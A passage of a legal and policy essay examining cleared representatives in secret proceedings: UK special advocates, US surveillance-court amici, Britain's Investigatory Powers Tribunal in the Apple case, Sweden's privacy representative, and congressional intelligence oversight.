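He largely agreed with the advocates about practical support. The Special Advocates' Support Office, which handles their secret papers and helps them prepare cases, was acutely short of staff by 2015. It improved for about 18 months from May 2016, declined, and improved again after June 2018. Training had almost stopped during the five years under review. In Northern Ireland, advocates often had to read files on premises provided by bodies such as the police and the Ministry of Defence, which can be defendants in these cases.

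The government had also failed to keep a promise ministers made while the Act was before Parliament, that advocates would be able to search a database of summaries of past closed judgments. Officials produced a first version in 2012 and then let it lapse, although a government factsheet still described it in 2014. Judges later set up a library of paper copies in a secure part of the Royal Courts of Justice in London. When Ouseley inspected it, he found that no advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used it.

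The advocates said that government lawyers could cite closed judgments the advocates had never heard of. Ouseley was not persuaded that this had put them at a real disadvantage. The support office and the government's lawyers both received copies of every closed judgment, but neither had a good way to search them. Few of the judgments contained points that mattered beyond their own case. He still wanted the database of closed judgments built quickly, because both sides were wasting effort without it.

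### The refusal to take new cases

Ministers published Ouseley's report about a year after he submitted it and took another 18 months to respond. Many advocates had lost patience by then. Twenty-five of them, including 16 King's Counsel (senior barristers), told the Attorney General on 15 April 2024 that they would accept no new appointments. McCullough (2024), a special advocate since 2002, described them as a substantial majority of those doing the work. Rozenberg (2024) pointed out in *Secret courts in crisis* that a judge had just made an order that might fail if no advocate would act.

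The UK Government responded six weeks later in *Closed material procedure* (2024), published on the last day before Parliament dissolved for a general election. Ministers agreed to propose six changes to the court rules and to consult on new guidance. One change would let advocates raise grounds of challenge that the excluded party did not know about. Another would formally recognise an existing arrangement for agreeing messages without going to the court each time. Ministers also promised a database of summaries, a second database of full judgments and an office in Belfast, but gave no dates.

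They rejected four of Ouseley's 20 recommendations, including the one on mediation. They said that mediation discussions generally covered only open matters, and that an advocate who had read secret files might reveal something in an insecure room. This does not fully answer Ouseley's argument, because negotiators who have read the closed file can take it into account in their offer without mentioning it.

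McCullough (2024), in *Washed-up*, called the promises non-committal and complained that ministers had not consulted the advocates. McCullough reports that almost every special advocate on the list wrote to the Attorney General on 1 July to express disappointment. Those who had refused new work said they would continue to refuse it, and most of the others said they were keeping their position under review. The incoming Attorney General, Richard Hermer, had worked on many closed cases as a barrister.

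It is not publicly clear how many of the 25 have since returned, but the system kept running. Temple Garden Chambers announced a new appointment in April 2025 (*Emilie Pottle appointed as a Special Advocate by the Attorney-General*, 2025), and five special advocates appeared at a single High Court hearing in May 2026 (*Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan*, 2026).

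Some of their work has involved secrets of national importance. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2026), the Ministry of Defence began disclosing a 2022 data breach in late 2023, during closed hearings of cases about relocating Afghans. The breach had led the ministry to set up an unpublicised relocation scheme, and a court order stopped anyone from reporting it.

### The files in Rachel Toney's safe

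In a recent case, *Al-Libi v Home Office*, a special advocate changed the course of the litigation. The effect is unusually clear, mainly because of how the other side reacted. Chamberlain (2026), by then a High Court judge, set out the events in an open judgment.

Abu Faraj al-Libi, a detainee at Guantánamo Bay, is suing the British government. He alleges that its intelligence services sent questions for his interrogators at secret CIA prisons when they knew, or should have known, that he was being tortured. Rachel Toney, one of his special advocates, had previously acted in a similar claim by Abu Zubaydah, which settled in July 2025. She still had closed files from that case in her safe, although she had twice asked officials to collect some of them. She used them to argue that the government should search for and disclose more in al-Libi's case, and in December 2025 Chamberlain ruled in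 her favour.

The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) had asked for the files back before anyone there knew she was using them, but its requests became urgent once she was. On 20 January 2026, a security officer from the department that supplies the government's lawyers emailed her to say that staff would collect everything that day, including her notes. She replied 23 minutes later that she was away, did not agree to anyone removing what she had written, and would like another date. The officer had already left and did not see her message.

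Staff at her chambers let the visitors in. One of them was on the legal team defending the government against al-Libi. The visitors took the files and deleted a folder from her secure computer. Meanwhile, lawyers at SIS and its domestic counterpart, MI5, had discussed reporting her to her vetting officer, her professional regulator or the Attorney General.

Chamberlain found that the visit was lawful and that SIS had not acted for an improper purpose. The visitors had sealed the papers in tamper-proof bags, and no lawyer for the government had read them. But he said there had never been any basis to suggest that Toney had behaved improperly, and he called the presence of someone from the opposing team "glaringly inappropriate". The government returned the material in February under an agreed court order, and the head of its legal service apologised for "a collective failure".

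He also criticised the support office, which sits inside the same government department, for not resisting. In *Tariq*, the Supreme Court had accepted assurances that an internal barrier kept the office separate from the government's other lawyers. Lord Mance reasoned that if anyone suspected a gap, it would "at once be brought to light". This gap came to light only after the visitors had removed the files from her safe.

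Chamberlain also ruled that an advocate who wants to use closed documents from one case in another needs permission from the court or from the party that supplied them. He would certainly have given Toney permission. The same rule applies to ordinary lawyers, but it means an advocate may have to reveal a planned challenge to pursue it. Chamberlain put off deciding whether to take further action until the government had produced a new protocol for collecting files.

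### The Omagh families

In August 1998 a car bomb in Omagh, Northern Ireland, killed 29 people and two unborn children. A public inquiry is now investigating whether British authorities could have prevented the attack, and much of its evidence concerns intelligence. Most groups of bereaved families and survivors asked for special advocates to represent them in closed hearings, which they could not attend but state bodies might.

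In November 2025, Lord Turnbull, the chair of the Omagh Bombing Inquiry, refused applications to appoint special advocates. In his *Ruling on the Applications for the Appointment of Special Advocates*, he held that Parliament had deliberately left them out of the law on public inquiries, and said he would not have asked for them even if he could. The inquiry has its own barristers to test the evidence, and some members of its legal team have worked as special advocates. Unlike special advocates, the team can keep talking to the families after reading the secret files. Special advocates would also have needed time to master the open evidence, which already ran to about 400,000 pages on the inquiry's system.

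The families worried that nobody in the closed hearings would independently check whether the inquiry had made a legal error. Turnbull accepted that he might make mistakes but thought his legal team was a sufficient safeguard. In support, he cited the European Court of Human Rights, which had relied on the findings of the British inquiry into the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko. That inquiry had heard closed evidence after refusing Litvinenko's widow a special advocate.

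Turnbull's point about contact is strong, and it resembles the case for Israel's system, in which the judge who reads the secret file can still question the detainee. The inquiry has a similar weakness, because its barristers work for the inquiry and no lawyer in a closed hearing is there solely to represent the families. The families can suggest only general topics for the hearing to explore.

The families have a lot at stake in those hearings. The Irish Times reported that in November 2026 a former senior police officer told the inquiry he believed one of the people who took the bomb to Omagh was an agent (*Omagh bomber was an informer who was protected at expense of investigation*, 2026). Records that could confirm or refute this may well be among those the families cannot read.

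### Why the effect is hard to measure

Toney's success is known because a judge described it in public. Most of what special advocates do has no public record, because settlements are confidential and reasons based on secret evidence are in closed judgments. Nobody can rerun a case without its advocate, or under the old rules, to see whether the result would change. Ouseley acknowledged that no one could know how the settled cases would otherwise have ended.

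The official statistics are little help in judging what special advocates have achieved. Ouseley found that readers of the government's annual reports could not follow an individual case from one year to the next. The report for the year to June 2022 did not appear until January 2024. Ministers have since accepted a better format that should show the outcome of each case, but Ouseley did not ask them to count the passages that advocates persuaded the government or the judge to release.

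Even that count would be hard to interpret. Suppose officials withhold 100 passages and release 40 after the advocate objects. If a more careful look would have led officials to release 35 of them anyway, the advocate's objections account for only five. Advocates complain that officials withhold whole documents by default, which suggests that this could happen. The count could also understate the advocate's effect, because officials who expect a challenge may release more at the start.

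Publishing old closed judgments would allow some checking. One respondent to the review suggested that a judge reconsider about every ten years whether they should stay secret. Ouseley opposed later publication unless there was no risk that parties would try to reopen their cases, and he doubted that the benefit would justify the work. But a party would be most likely to try to reopen a case if the judgment contained a mistake that only they could have spotted, the kind of error a special advocate is least able to catch.

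The remaining evidence is largely testimony from special advocates and judges, the only people outside government who have seen closed proceedings first-hand, as McCullough observed in the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). Judges have generally expressed confidence in the system, but they may find it hard to notice evidence that nobody could put before them. The advocates have reason to stress what they lack. Where the two groups agree, as they did about the poor support in Northern Ireland, the finding is fairly reliable.

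### A limited defence

With so little evidence about outcomes, much of the argument is about principle. Lui defends only part of the practice in *A limited case for the closed material procedure* (2024). He rejects the common argument that a closed procedure is justified because it lets the judge see all the relevant evidence. More evidence may make a decision less accurate if some of it is unreliable, for example because it comes from an informant with a grudge that only the excluded party knows about. Lui also takes seriously the objections that people deserve a chance to answer the case against them, whatever the result, and that secrecy weakens public accountability and confidence in the courts.

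Lui argues that a closed procedure is still justified if the material clearly helps the excluded party and the court could not otherwise consider it. In the torture claim, the telegram showing that British officers supplied questions would meet both conditions, and using it in a closed hearing would leave the claimant at least as well off. The judge would decide whether the conditions were met, and would have to stop the closed procedure if they no longer were. Lui concedes that even this departs from open justice, but he thinks that in such cases the objection is too weak to rule the procedure out.

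Lui's argument is persuasive for the first telegram, but it does not cover the second, which records the officers' protest. It would let the judge read the evidence against the government but not the government's reply. Ministers would have little reason to seek a closed procedure on those terms. Lui answers that a government acting in good faith wants more from a case than to win it. Even so, his defence does not justify much of the actual use of closed material. The arms sales case comes close to what he has in mind, but it took place under an Act that also lets the government use secret evidence against a claimant.

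A judge may also struggle to tell which documents help someone who cannot comment on them. The informant's report that placed a man in a flat on 14 March looks like evidence against him until he explains that he was in hospital. If he is suing over restrictions that the report led to, it may be his best evidence that the informant was wrong. A judge who did not know he was in hospital would probably leave the report out under Lui's test. This would stop the government from using a false report against him, but it would also stop his advocate from showing it was false.

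## Advocates for the public in secret surveillance courts

A man who faces restrictions because of secret evidence knows there is a case against him and that he has an advocate. He can send the advocate his diary, complain about an unfair hearing and try to appeal. But a court that approves a surveillance programme may affect millions of people, most of whom never learn that an agency has collected their messages. A lawyer can argue on their behalf, but none of them can instruct the lawyer, notice a mistake or decide whether to appeal.

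An advocate without a client largely avoids the worst handicap of a special advocate, who cannot ask the client the question that would reveal an alibi like a hospital stay. Courts that review whole programmes mostly consider general questions, such as what a statute allows or how long an agency may keep people's emails, and a lawyer can argue about those without knowing anyone's alibi.

Deciding what to argue for is harder. An excluded party normally wants to win, but members of the public want both privacy and protection from attack, and they disagree about the balance. Their advocate has to choose how far to press the case for privacy without being able to consult them.

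### A court that hears one side

Congress created the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) in 1978, after investigators found that the executive branch had spied on Americans because of their political views. The Chief Justice chooses the court's 11 federal judges for single seven-year terms. To monitor someone's communications, the government must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which can include a terrorist group or one of its members. Only the government appears at the hearing. It owes the court a heightened duty of candour because nobody else is there to correct it.

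Some members of Congress objected in 1978 that no one would argue against the government. Patel and Koreh (2021) explain in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* that most of the others were reassured because judges also grant search warrants after hearing only from the government. The comparison was inexact because the subject of an ordinary search usually finds out about it and can challenge it later, while most targets of intelligence surveillance never find out.

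The comparison became much weaker after the attacks of September 2001, when the court began to approve whole programmes. It ruled that the National Security Agency (NSA) could collect Americans' phone records in bulk, because some of them might reveal links to terrorists. Under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, the court annually reviewed agencies' rules for collecting foreigners' communications from American companies, but did not approve each target. James Robertson, a former FISC judge, said this work had turned the court into "something like an administrative agency".

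### The advocate Congress decided against

The public learned how the court had interpreted the law on phone records only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked secret documents. Members of Congress responded by proposing a permanent special advocate. The most ambitious proposal would have created an independent office to oppose the government in the FISC. Its head could have intervened in cases, demanded some kinds of evidence, asked judges to reconsider old orders and appealed new ones.

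Two objections weakened support for the idea. John Bates, a former presiding judge of the FISC, wrote to Congress that the government would tell the court less if everything it disclosed also went to an independent opponent. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned in 2014 that giving a public advocate the right to appeal might be unconstitutional, because American federal courts decide disputes between parties with a personal stake, and an official who represents the public has suffered no injury of their own.

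In the USA Freedom Act of 2015, Congress settled for an amicus, an adviser to the court. The FISC must appoint one when it thinks an application "presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless it finds that an appointment is "not appropriate", which it does not have to explain. It may also appoint an amicus in any other case.

For the compulsory appointments, the court chooses from a pool of people selected by the FISC and its appeal court. Everyone in the pool is eligible to see classified information. An amicus may argue for privacy and civil liberties, or may instead supply technical information or other legal arguments. An amicus can read the application, earlier rulings and other material that the court considers relevant, but has no general right to see everything the judges see and cannot appeal.

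### The first five years

Patel and Koreh examined how the system had worked since 2015. Both were from the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance. They judged the system by whether it had met reformers' hopes that the court would appoint an amicus in every important case and become less ready to side with the government.

Their main evidence was the 45 decisions that the government had declassified since the Act, many with passages blacked out. They counted 17 appointments in 13 cases, but could read rulings in only nine of those cases and amicus briefs in six. Even so, appointments had clearly increased. From 1979 until Snowden's leak, the courts are known to have accepted amicus briefs in just one case.

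Judges still chose not to appoint an amicus in several cases that appeared to need one. In June 2015, the government wanted to keep collecting phone records in bulk although its legal authority had briefly lapsed. Judge Dennis Saylor agreed that the question was novel or significant, but thought the answer was too obvious to need an amicus. Patel and Koreh object that Congress had told the court to appoint one when a question was new or important, however easy it seemed. A judge who has heard only one side may also find a question easier than it is.

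Later that year, Judge Thomas Hogan approved the first application under the Act's new limits on phone records. A central issue was the meaning of "specific selection term", which was supposed to prevent bulk collection. Congress had considered the term important enough to single out rulings on it for possible publication. Hogan did not discuss appointing an amicus on that point.

In the third and more serious case, the court learned in 2016 that NSA analysts had for years been searching part of the Section 702 collection in ways that its rules prohibited. Judge Rosemary Collyer criticised the agency's institutional "lack of candor" and delayed the programme's yearly renewal. In April 2017 she approved an arrangement in which the NSA would stop collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, and in return its analysts could use Americans' names and other identifiers to search more of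 what it still collected. She had several months to appoint an amicus but did not, and she did not explain why. The episode also undercuts Bates's objection, because the NSA had withheld important facts from the court when it had no opponent there.

John Cline, a defence lawyer, resigned from the pool in December 2017. In more than two years he had not received a single case.

Patel and Koreh also found no public sign that an amicus had ever taken part in an application to monitor a particular person. In such cases the absent person's knowledge matters as much as in a deportation hearing. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the FBI had made serious errors and omissions in its applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The applications left out that Page had told another US agency about his contacts with Russian intelligence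 officers. Page could have pointed this out immediately, but nobody can consult the target of secret surveillance. An amicus would have had to find it in the government's files. The Justice Department later conceded that at least two of the four surveillance orders were invalid.

After that report, the court appointed David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, to review the FBI's proposed reforms. Kris said the reforms did not go far enough. The court adopted a version of his proposal to make the field agent closest to the case vouch for the facts, and ordered the government to report misconduct. It did not order the additional accuracy checks he wanted.

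### How often the court agreed

Kris did better than most advocates before the FISC, which rejected or passed over nearly all the main legal arguments that Patel and Koreh were able to trace. In 2015 Kenneth Cuccinelli, a former attorney general of Virginia, relied on an ordinary appeals court's ruling that the bulk collection of phone records had been illegal. The FISC replied that the ruling did not bind it and that Congress had since allowed the programme to continue for six months. Preston Burton questioned how the government would store and use the old records, and the court approved the government's plan without addressing his points.

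In 2016 Marc Zwillinger, a privacy lawyer, argued against collecting the digits people press after a phone call connects, which can include passwords and bank account numbers. Ordinary courts had consistently refused to let police collect them without a full warrant. The FISC's appeal court allowed such collection for foreign intelligence, partly because the government was generally barred from using the sensitive digits in its investigations.

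The amici may have been useful despite these defeats. Some of the government's applications may have been lawful, in which case even a good amicus would have lost. The government withdrew or changed a handful of applications after learning that the court was considering appointing an amicus. Little is known about these cases, but they suggest that an amicus may have an effect without appearing. Officials may also draft an application more carefully when they expect someone to attack it, and the rulings would not show this.

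The clearest gain was that the public saw more of the judges' reasoning. Before Snowden's leak, the public had seen six decisions in 35 years. The amici don't deserve all the credit for the 45 that followed, because the 2015 Act also required officials to review significant rulings for release. But when an amicus had appeared in a case, the judge often had to answer the arguments for privacy in writing, and Congress and the press could then evaluate the answer.

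### Ten years of argument about FBI searches

One proposal by an amicus eventually became law. Section 702 allowed agencies to target only foreigners abroad, but they also collected the messages those foreigners exchanged with Americans. FBI staff could search those messages for an American's name without a warrant, even when looking for evidence of an ordinary crime. Suppose an accountant in Ohio emails a cousin overseas whom the NSA is monitoring. An FBI agent who later suspects her of fraud could search her name and read the emails without a judge first finding any reason to suspect her.

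Amy Jeffress, a former national security prosecutor, was the amicus in the court's 2015 review of the programme. She told Judge Hogan that she saw herself as an adviser on whether the programme was lawful, not as "a privacy and civil liberties advocate, broadly speaking". She argued that FBI searches were "virtually unrestricted" and that each had to be reasonable in its own right under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. She asked only that FBI staff write down why a search for an American was likely to find foreign intelligence, as NSA and CIA staff already did, whereas civil liberties groups wanted the FBI to get a warrant.

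Hogan refused, reasoning that the law allowed the FBI to keep evidence of crimes, so it would be strange to stop it from looking for it. He also thought the risk to privacy was small, because searches about ordinary crime rarely turned up Section 702 intelligence. To test that assumption, he ordered the FBI to report each time its staff read an American's information after a search that was not meant to find foreign intelligence.

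By the 2018 review, the court knew much more about the FBI's searches. The FBI had run over three million on one system in 2017, a count that includes searches for foreigners. In 2017 and 2018, at least 78,475 searches broke the rule that each must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. One covered 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to FBI buildings and systems, and staff ran it against the advice of the FBI's general counsel. The Justice Department audited so few searches that it could easily have missed other violations.

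Jeffress appeared again, with two other amici. By then, Congress had told the FBI to record each search term that referred to an American. The FBI proposed to log all its searches without marking which ones were about Americans. Judge James Boasberg ruled in October 2018 that this did not satisfy the law. He also held that, after so many improper searches, the FBI's rules were inadequate under the statute and the Fourth Amendment unless staff wrote down their reasons, much as the amici had proposed. He did not adopt their broader theory that each search needs its own constitutional analysis.

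The government appealed, and in July 2019 the appeal court upheld the ruling on records but left the constitutional question undecided. The FBI then changed its rules on both points, and the FISC approved the changes that September. Staff had to mark searches about Americans and write a justification before reading the contents of any Section 702 messages those searches found. Patel and Koreh note that the courts called such changes "modest".

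The amici's proposal had hardly changed since 2015, but the government's own disclosures had since provided new evidence for it. In 2015, Jeffress could describe the danger but could not show that it was real. She also had no right to appeal when she lost, whereas the government could appeal when it lost in 2018.

The new rules did not end the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the FISC described extensive improper FBI searches again in 2022. In 2024 Congress wrote the written justification into law and required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before most searches about Americans. According to official figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), FBI searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then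 rose to 7,413 in 2025.

The broader constitutional argument did better in an ordinary court, where a defendant made it. Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent US resident convicted in a terrorism case, challenged the government's use of Section 702 searches against him. In 2019 an appeals court favoured treating such searches as separate events under the Fourth Amendment, and in February 2025 a trial judge ruled that the government normally needs a warrant for them. The judge still allowed the evidence because she found that the agents had acted in good faith. Hasbajrami had been able to appeal, which Jeffress could not do, but few people in his position learn that they have grounds to appeal.

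### A default appointment with a narrower brief

The 2024 Act also requires the court to appoint at least one amicus for its yearly Section 702 review, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or would probably cause undue delay. Collyer had appointed none in 2017. If the court appoints an amicus, it has up to 60 days to rule instead of the usual 30, and longer in extraordinary circumstances. Where practicable, the amicus should have expertise in both privacy and intelligence collection, which favours former officials.

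The same Act confined amici to the issues the court identifies. This was already common practice, and in 2015 Jeffress had addressed only two questions, both set by the court. As a fixed rule, it prevents the amicus from raising a problem the judge has overlooked. Suppose the court asks how long the NSA may keep certain messages, and the amicus notices in the file that analysts are searching for journalists by name. The amicus would have to persuade the judge to add the issue before arguing about it. An advocate with a client would normally be free, and often obliged, to raise it.

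Reformers had wanted to strengthen the role of amici instead. In 2020 the Senate voted by a large majority to do so, but the provision never became law. Later proposals would have given amici all the information before the court and let them ask for an appeal. The Congressional Research Service repeated the objection that an amicus has suffered no personal injury. It suggested a possible way around this: letting the appeal court review FISC rulings on its own initiative and letting amici propose which ones.

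### What happened in 2026

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date, and reformers have used each renewal to seek changes. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) reported that the House of Representatives failed to extend the law on 11 June 2026, and it lapsed the next day.

Surveillance continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and the FISC had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. The Brennan Center calculates that this approval runs until 17 March 2027. The order was still secret in early December, although the two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked in the spring for its release within 15 days. The public therefore cannot read any arguments an amicus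 made or the court's response to them.

The general amicus provision is in a part of the 1978 Act that did not expire. But if Congress never revives Section 702, amici will lose the yearly review in which they have had their best-known success. The government would generally have to apply to the FISC for each target separately, and Patel and Koreh found no amicus in cases of that kind.

Congress had not agreed on a renewal by 18 November. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described a plan to add one to the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. More than 25 civil liberties groups opposed the plan and mainly demanded that searches about Americans require a warrant. A judge would then decide each case, but the warrant requirement alone would not give the American a lawyer.

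### Apple and the three kinds of hearing

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about surveillance by public bodies, so its cases, unlike the FISC's, have a complainant. When the Tribunal has to exclude complainants from part of a hearing, it can ask its own barrister, called counsel to the Tribunal, to make the arguments they would have made.

Its most prominent current case concerns Apple. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the means of helping the authorities obtain data. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice. According to press reports, the notice required Apple to keep a way of reading its customers' encrypted data so that intelligence agencies could access it. Apple brought a claim, and so did the campaign groups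 Privacy International and Liberty, together with two individuals.

The government at first wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's claim secret. The Tribunal rejected that in April 2025 and named the parties. The next dispute was whether the government had to confirm that the notice existed. The Home Secretary said that confirming or denying it would damage national security.

The three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), heard the argument in three parts on 17 September 2026. Everyone attended the open part. The campaign groups and the two individuals had to leave for the private part, where Jason Beer, counsel to the Tribunal, made submissions supporting the absent claimants' interests. Apple stayed for the private part but had to leave for the closed part, where Beer made submissions for all the claimants.

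On 19 November the Tribunal ruled against the Home Secretary and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, write that no British court or tribunal had previously publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The Tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. It expects to hold the main hearing in the first half of 2027, but important parts will still be private.

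The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) praises the judges for testing the government's evidence instead of accepting it. The Home Secretary's witness said the government had always refused to say whether there was a notice. But newspapers had quoted officials discussing the demand, and the US Director of National Intelligence had announced online that Britain had agreed to drop it. The government said it had investigated the leaks without finding a source, but gave no details. It also produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done harm.

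It is hard to tell how much Beer contributed, because much of his work took place in closed session. Apple and the campaign groups also had strong lawyers of their own, and the press reports they relied on were public. Beer works for the Tribunal but had to speak for two sets of claimants whose interests may differ. Apple might be content to keep technical details secret, while the campaign groups might want them published. But the claimants could put their main arguments in open court first, so he knew what they wanted. An amicus in the FISC has no way of learning this from the public.

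### Sweden's privacy representative

Sweden has something closer to the permanent advocate that Congress rejected. Its Foreign Intelligence Court must approve the state's interception of communications in advance. A privacy protection representative attends the court's hearings and may read all the documents in a case and speak about them. The court can proceed without the representative only if waiting would seriously undermine the purpose of the surveillance.

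The government appoints the representatives for four-year terms from among lawyers and current or former judges. They represent the public's privacy interests in general, not any individual whose messages the state may intercept. This avoids the American problem of judges deciding that they do not need to hear from anyone else. But like the American amicus, the representatives have no client and cannot appeal.

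The European Court of Human Rights examined the system in *Centrum för rättvisa v Sweden* (2021). It counted the representative as a safeguard that partly made up for the Swedish court's secrecy. It still found that Sweden had violated the right to privacy, in part because there was no effective review after interception. The Swedish court had never held a public hearing, and all its decisions were confidential. Patel and Koreh could show that American amici usually lost, but nobody outside the Swedish system can tell how often its representatives object or whether the judges listen.

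## Legislators who see secrets on the public's behalf

Unlike Swedish privacy representatives and American amici, who also speak for the public, the members of Congress who oversee intelligence are elected. They can summon officials, change the law and cut off money. Several have described the job publicly, so more is known about their work than about that of most cleared proxies.

### The bargain of the 1970s

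In 1975 and 1976, Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike led separate inquiries into the intelligence agencies. Church's committee documented plots to assassinate foreign leaders and years of spying on Americans for political reasons. Until then, Congress had mostly relied on private briefings for a few senior members. Observers described these briefings as oral and often cursory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023).

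Deeks describes the settlement that followed, which some scholars call the "grand bargain". The agencies could keep running large secret operations, even inside the United States, but within statutory limits. The new surveillance court would approve wiretaps, and an intelligence committee in each chamber would examine the agencies' work in secret.

The bargain did not let Congress veto covert actions, which are operations meant to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. A 1980 law made clear that the President does not need Congress's approval to start one. Erwin (2013), in *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, explains that members can instead object privately, which may make a president reconsider, or use the budget. The CIA usually pays for a new covert action from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year, so members cannot stop the action from starting but may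 be able to cut off its funding later.

### Who gets told

Members of Congress do not need a security clearance, because their election entitles them to see classified information. House members, unlike senators, must swear an oath not to disclose it. How much legislators learn depends mainly on their committees and seniority.

| Group | Members | What they hear about | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full committees** | Everyone on the two intelligence committees | Most significant intelligence activities, and covert actions, normally before they begin | Statute |
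| **"Gang of Eight"** | The chair and senior opposition member of each committee, plus both parties' leaders in each chamber | Covert actions that the President considers exceptionally sensitive | Statute |
| **"Gang of Four"** | The chair and senior opposition member of each committee | Other sensitive activities, such as some intelligence collection | Custom |

The Gang of Eight dates from 1980. President Carter had not told the committees in advance about a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, because he feared a leak. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that presidents could tell a smaller group in such cases so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress agreed, but said it expected such cases to be "rare".

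After 180 days, a president who uses this procedure must either inform the full committees or explain to all their members why only the eight can still know the secret. The law's sponsors expected the eight to decide for themselves when to tell their colleagues, but Erwin found no committee rules for doing so.

Restricted briefings also tend to cut members off from expert help. Critics complained that members of the Gang of Eight could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they had heard with the rest of their committee. Supporters replied that members could still go straight to the President. Representative Peter Hoekstra called other members' claims of helplessness "nuts" and said he had once persuaded President George W. Bush to change a policy by going to him directly.

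Members outside the intelligence committees have even less support. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) says that a House member may have only two personal staff with clearances, and neither may see the most tightly controlled intelligence. A member who is allowed to read such a document therefore has to make sense of it without their help.

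### The power to publish

Either intelligence committee can vote to publish classified information if it decides publication would serve the public interest. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) sets out the steps. The President has five days to object in writing. If he or she objects to a Senate committee's decision, the full Senate considers the matter in closed session. It can approve publication, forbid it or leave the final decision to the committee. The House has a similar procedure.

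No special advocate or amicus has anything like this power, but the committees have rarely used it, partly because their leaders often share the executive's fears. In 2003 Senator Bob Graham asked the Senate committee's two leaders to seek the release of a 28-page chapter from Congress's inquiry into the September 2001 attacks. They declined because they thought releasing it might expose sources or harm open investigations. The chapter, which dealt with possible Saudi links to the hijackers, stayed secret until 2016.

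The executive has also questioned whether the Senate has the power to release classified information. Point of Order's *Does the Obama Administration Challenge the Senate's Authority to Release Classified Information* (2014) cited two court filings in which the Justice Department said the Senate committee could publish such material only after executive review. The Senate's own rules let it publish over the President's objection.

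### Rockefeller's letter

One of the leaders who turned Graham down was Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat from West Virginia who had become the committee's vice chairman in January 2003. By then he had another secret to worry about, an NSA surveillance programme. In October 2001 President Bush had authorised the agency to intercept, without court orders, international calls and emails to and from the United States if it believed one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. The NSA also collected phone and email records in bulk.

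At first officials told only the four leaders of the intelligence committees about the NSA's surveillance programme, and later two senators who dealt with defence spending. The programme was meant to gather intelligence, which the law does not count as covert action, so the limit on who was told was based on custom. In October 2002, when the programme was a year old, 31 of the committees' 35 members did not know it existed. That month Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, urged the committees at a public hearing to find out where Americans wanted to draw the line between security and liberty.

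*Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014) gives the perspective of his current and former staff. Officials briefed Rockefeller in January 2003 and again on 17 July. After the second briefing he wrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney. He wrote it by hand because, according to the journalist James Risen, officials had told him that no one else could write it for him.

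Rockefeller wrote to Cheney that the programme raised "profound oversight issues". He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult anyone who was, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". Cheney did not reply. Rockefeller had kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices as a record.

A lawyer's advice could have made a difference. The surveillance relied on a Justice Department opinion that the legal limits on wiretapping did not apply in wartime. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office responsible for such opinions in autumn 2003, rejected that reasoning and found another legal basis for the interceptions but not for part of the bulk collection. In March 2004 the acting attorney general refused to certify that part as lawful, and Bush suspended it until the surveillance court approved a version in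 July. Rockefeller had been uneasy about the programme for months, but he had no lawyer who could read the file and tell him where the legal argument was weak.

The briefings also let the administration claim that Congress had consented. In March 2004, during the dispute with the Justice Department, officials briefed the full Gang of Eight. According to a leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector general, Hayden continued the programme partly because those members had supported it. When the New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, the administration argued that Congress had backed it. Rockefeller responded by releasing his letter.

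The Washington Times (2005) reported that Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, was "puzzled" by the letter and disputed that Rockefeller had held such deep concerns. The letter is good evidence of those concerns, because Rockefeller wrote it on the day of the briefing, but it is weaker evidence that he had no way to act. He could have kept pressing the White House or argued privately for cutting the programme's funding. However, he could hardly have asked the committee to vote on publishing a secret that only he and Roberts were allowed to know.

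### Wyden's question

Ron Wyden, another Democrat on the Senate committee, understood the programme that worried him, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records that the surveillance court had approved. In 2011 he warned the Senate that people would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the law, but he could not tell the public what the interpretation was.

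On 12 March 2013, at a public hearing, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", then added "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false. He later said that he had sent Clapper the question a day in advance and that his staff had given Clapper's office a chance to correct the answer afterwards, but Clapper let it stand.

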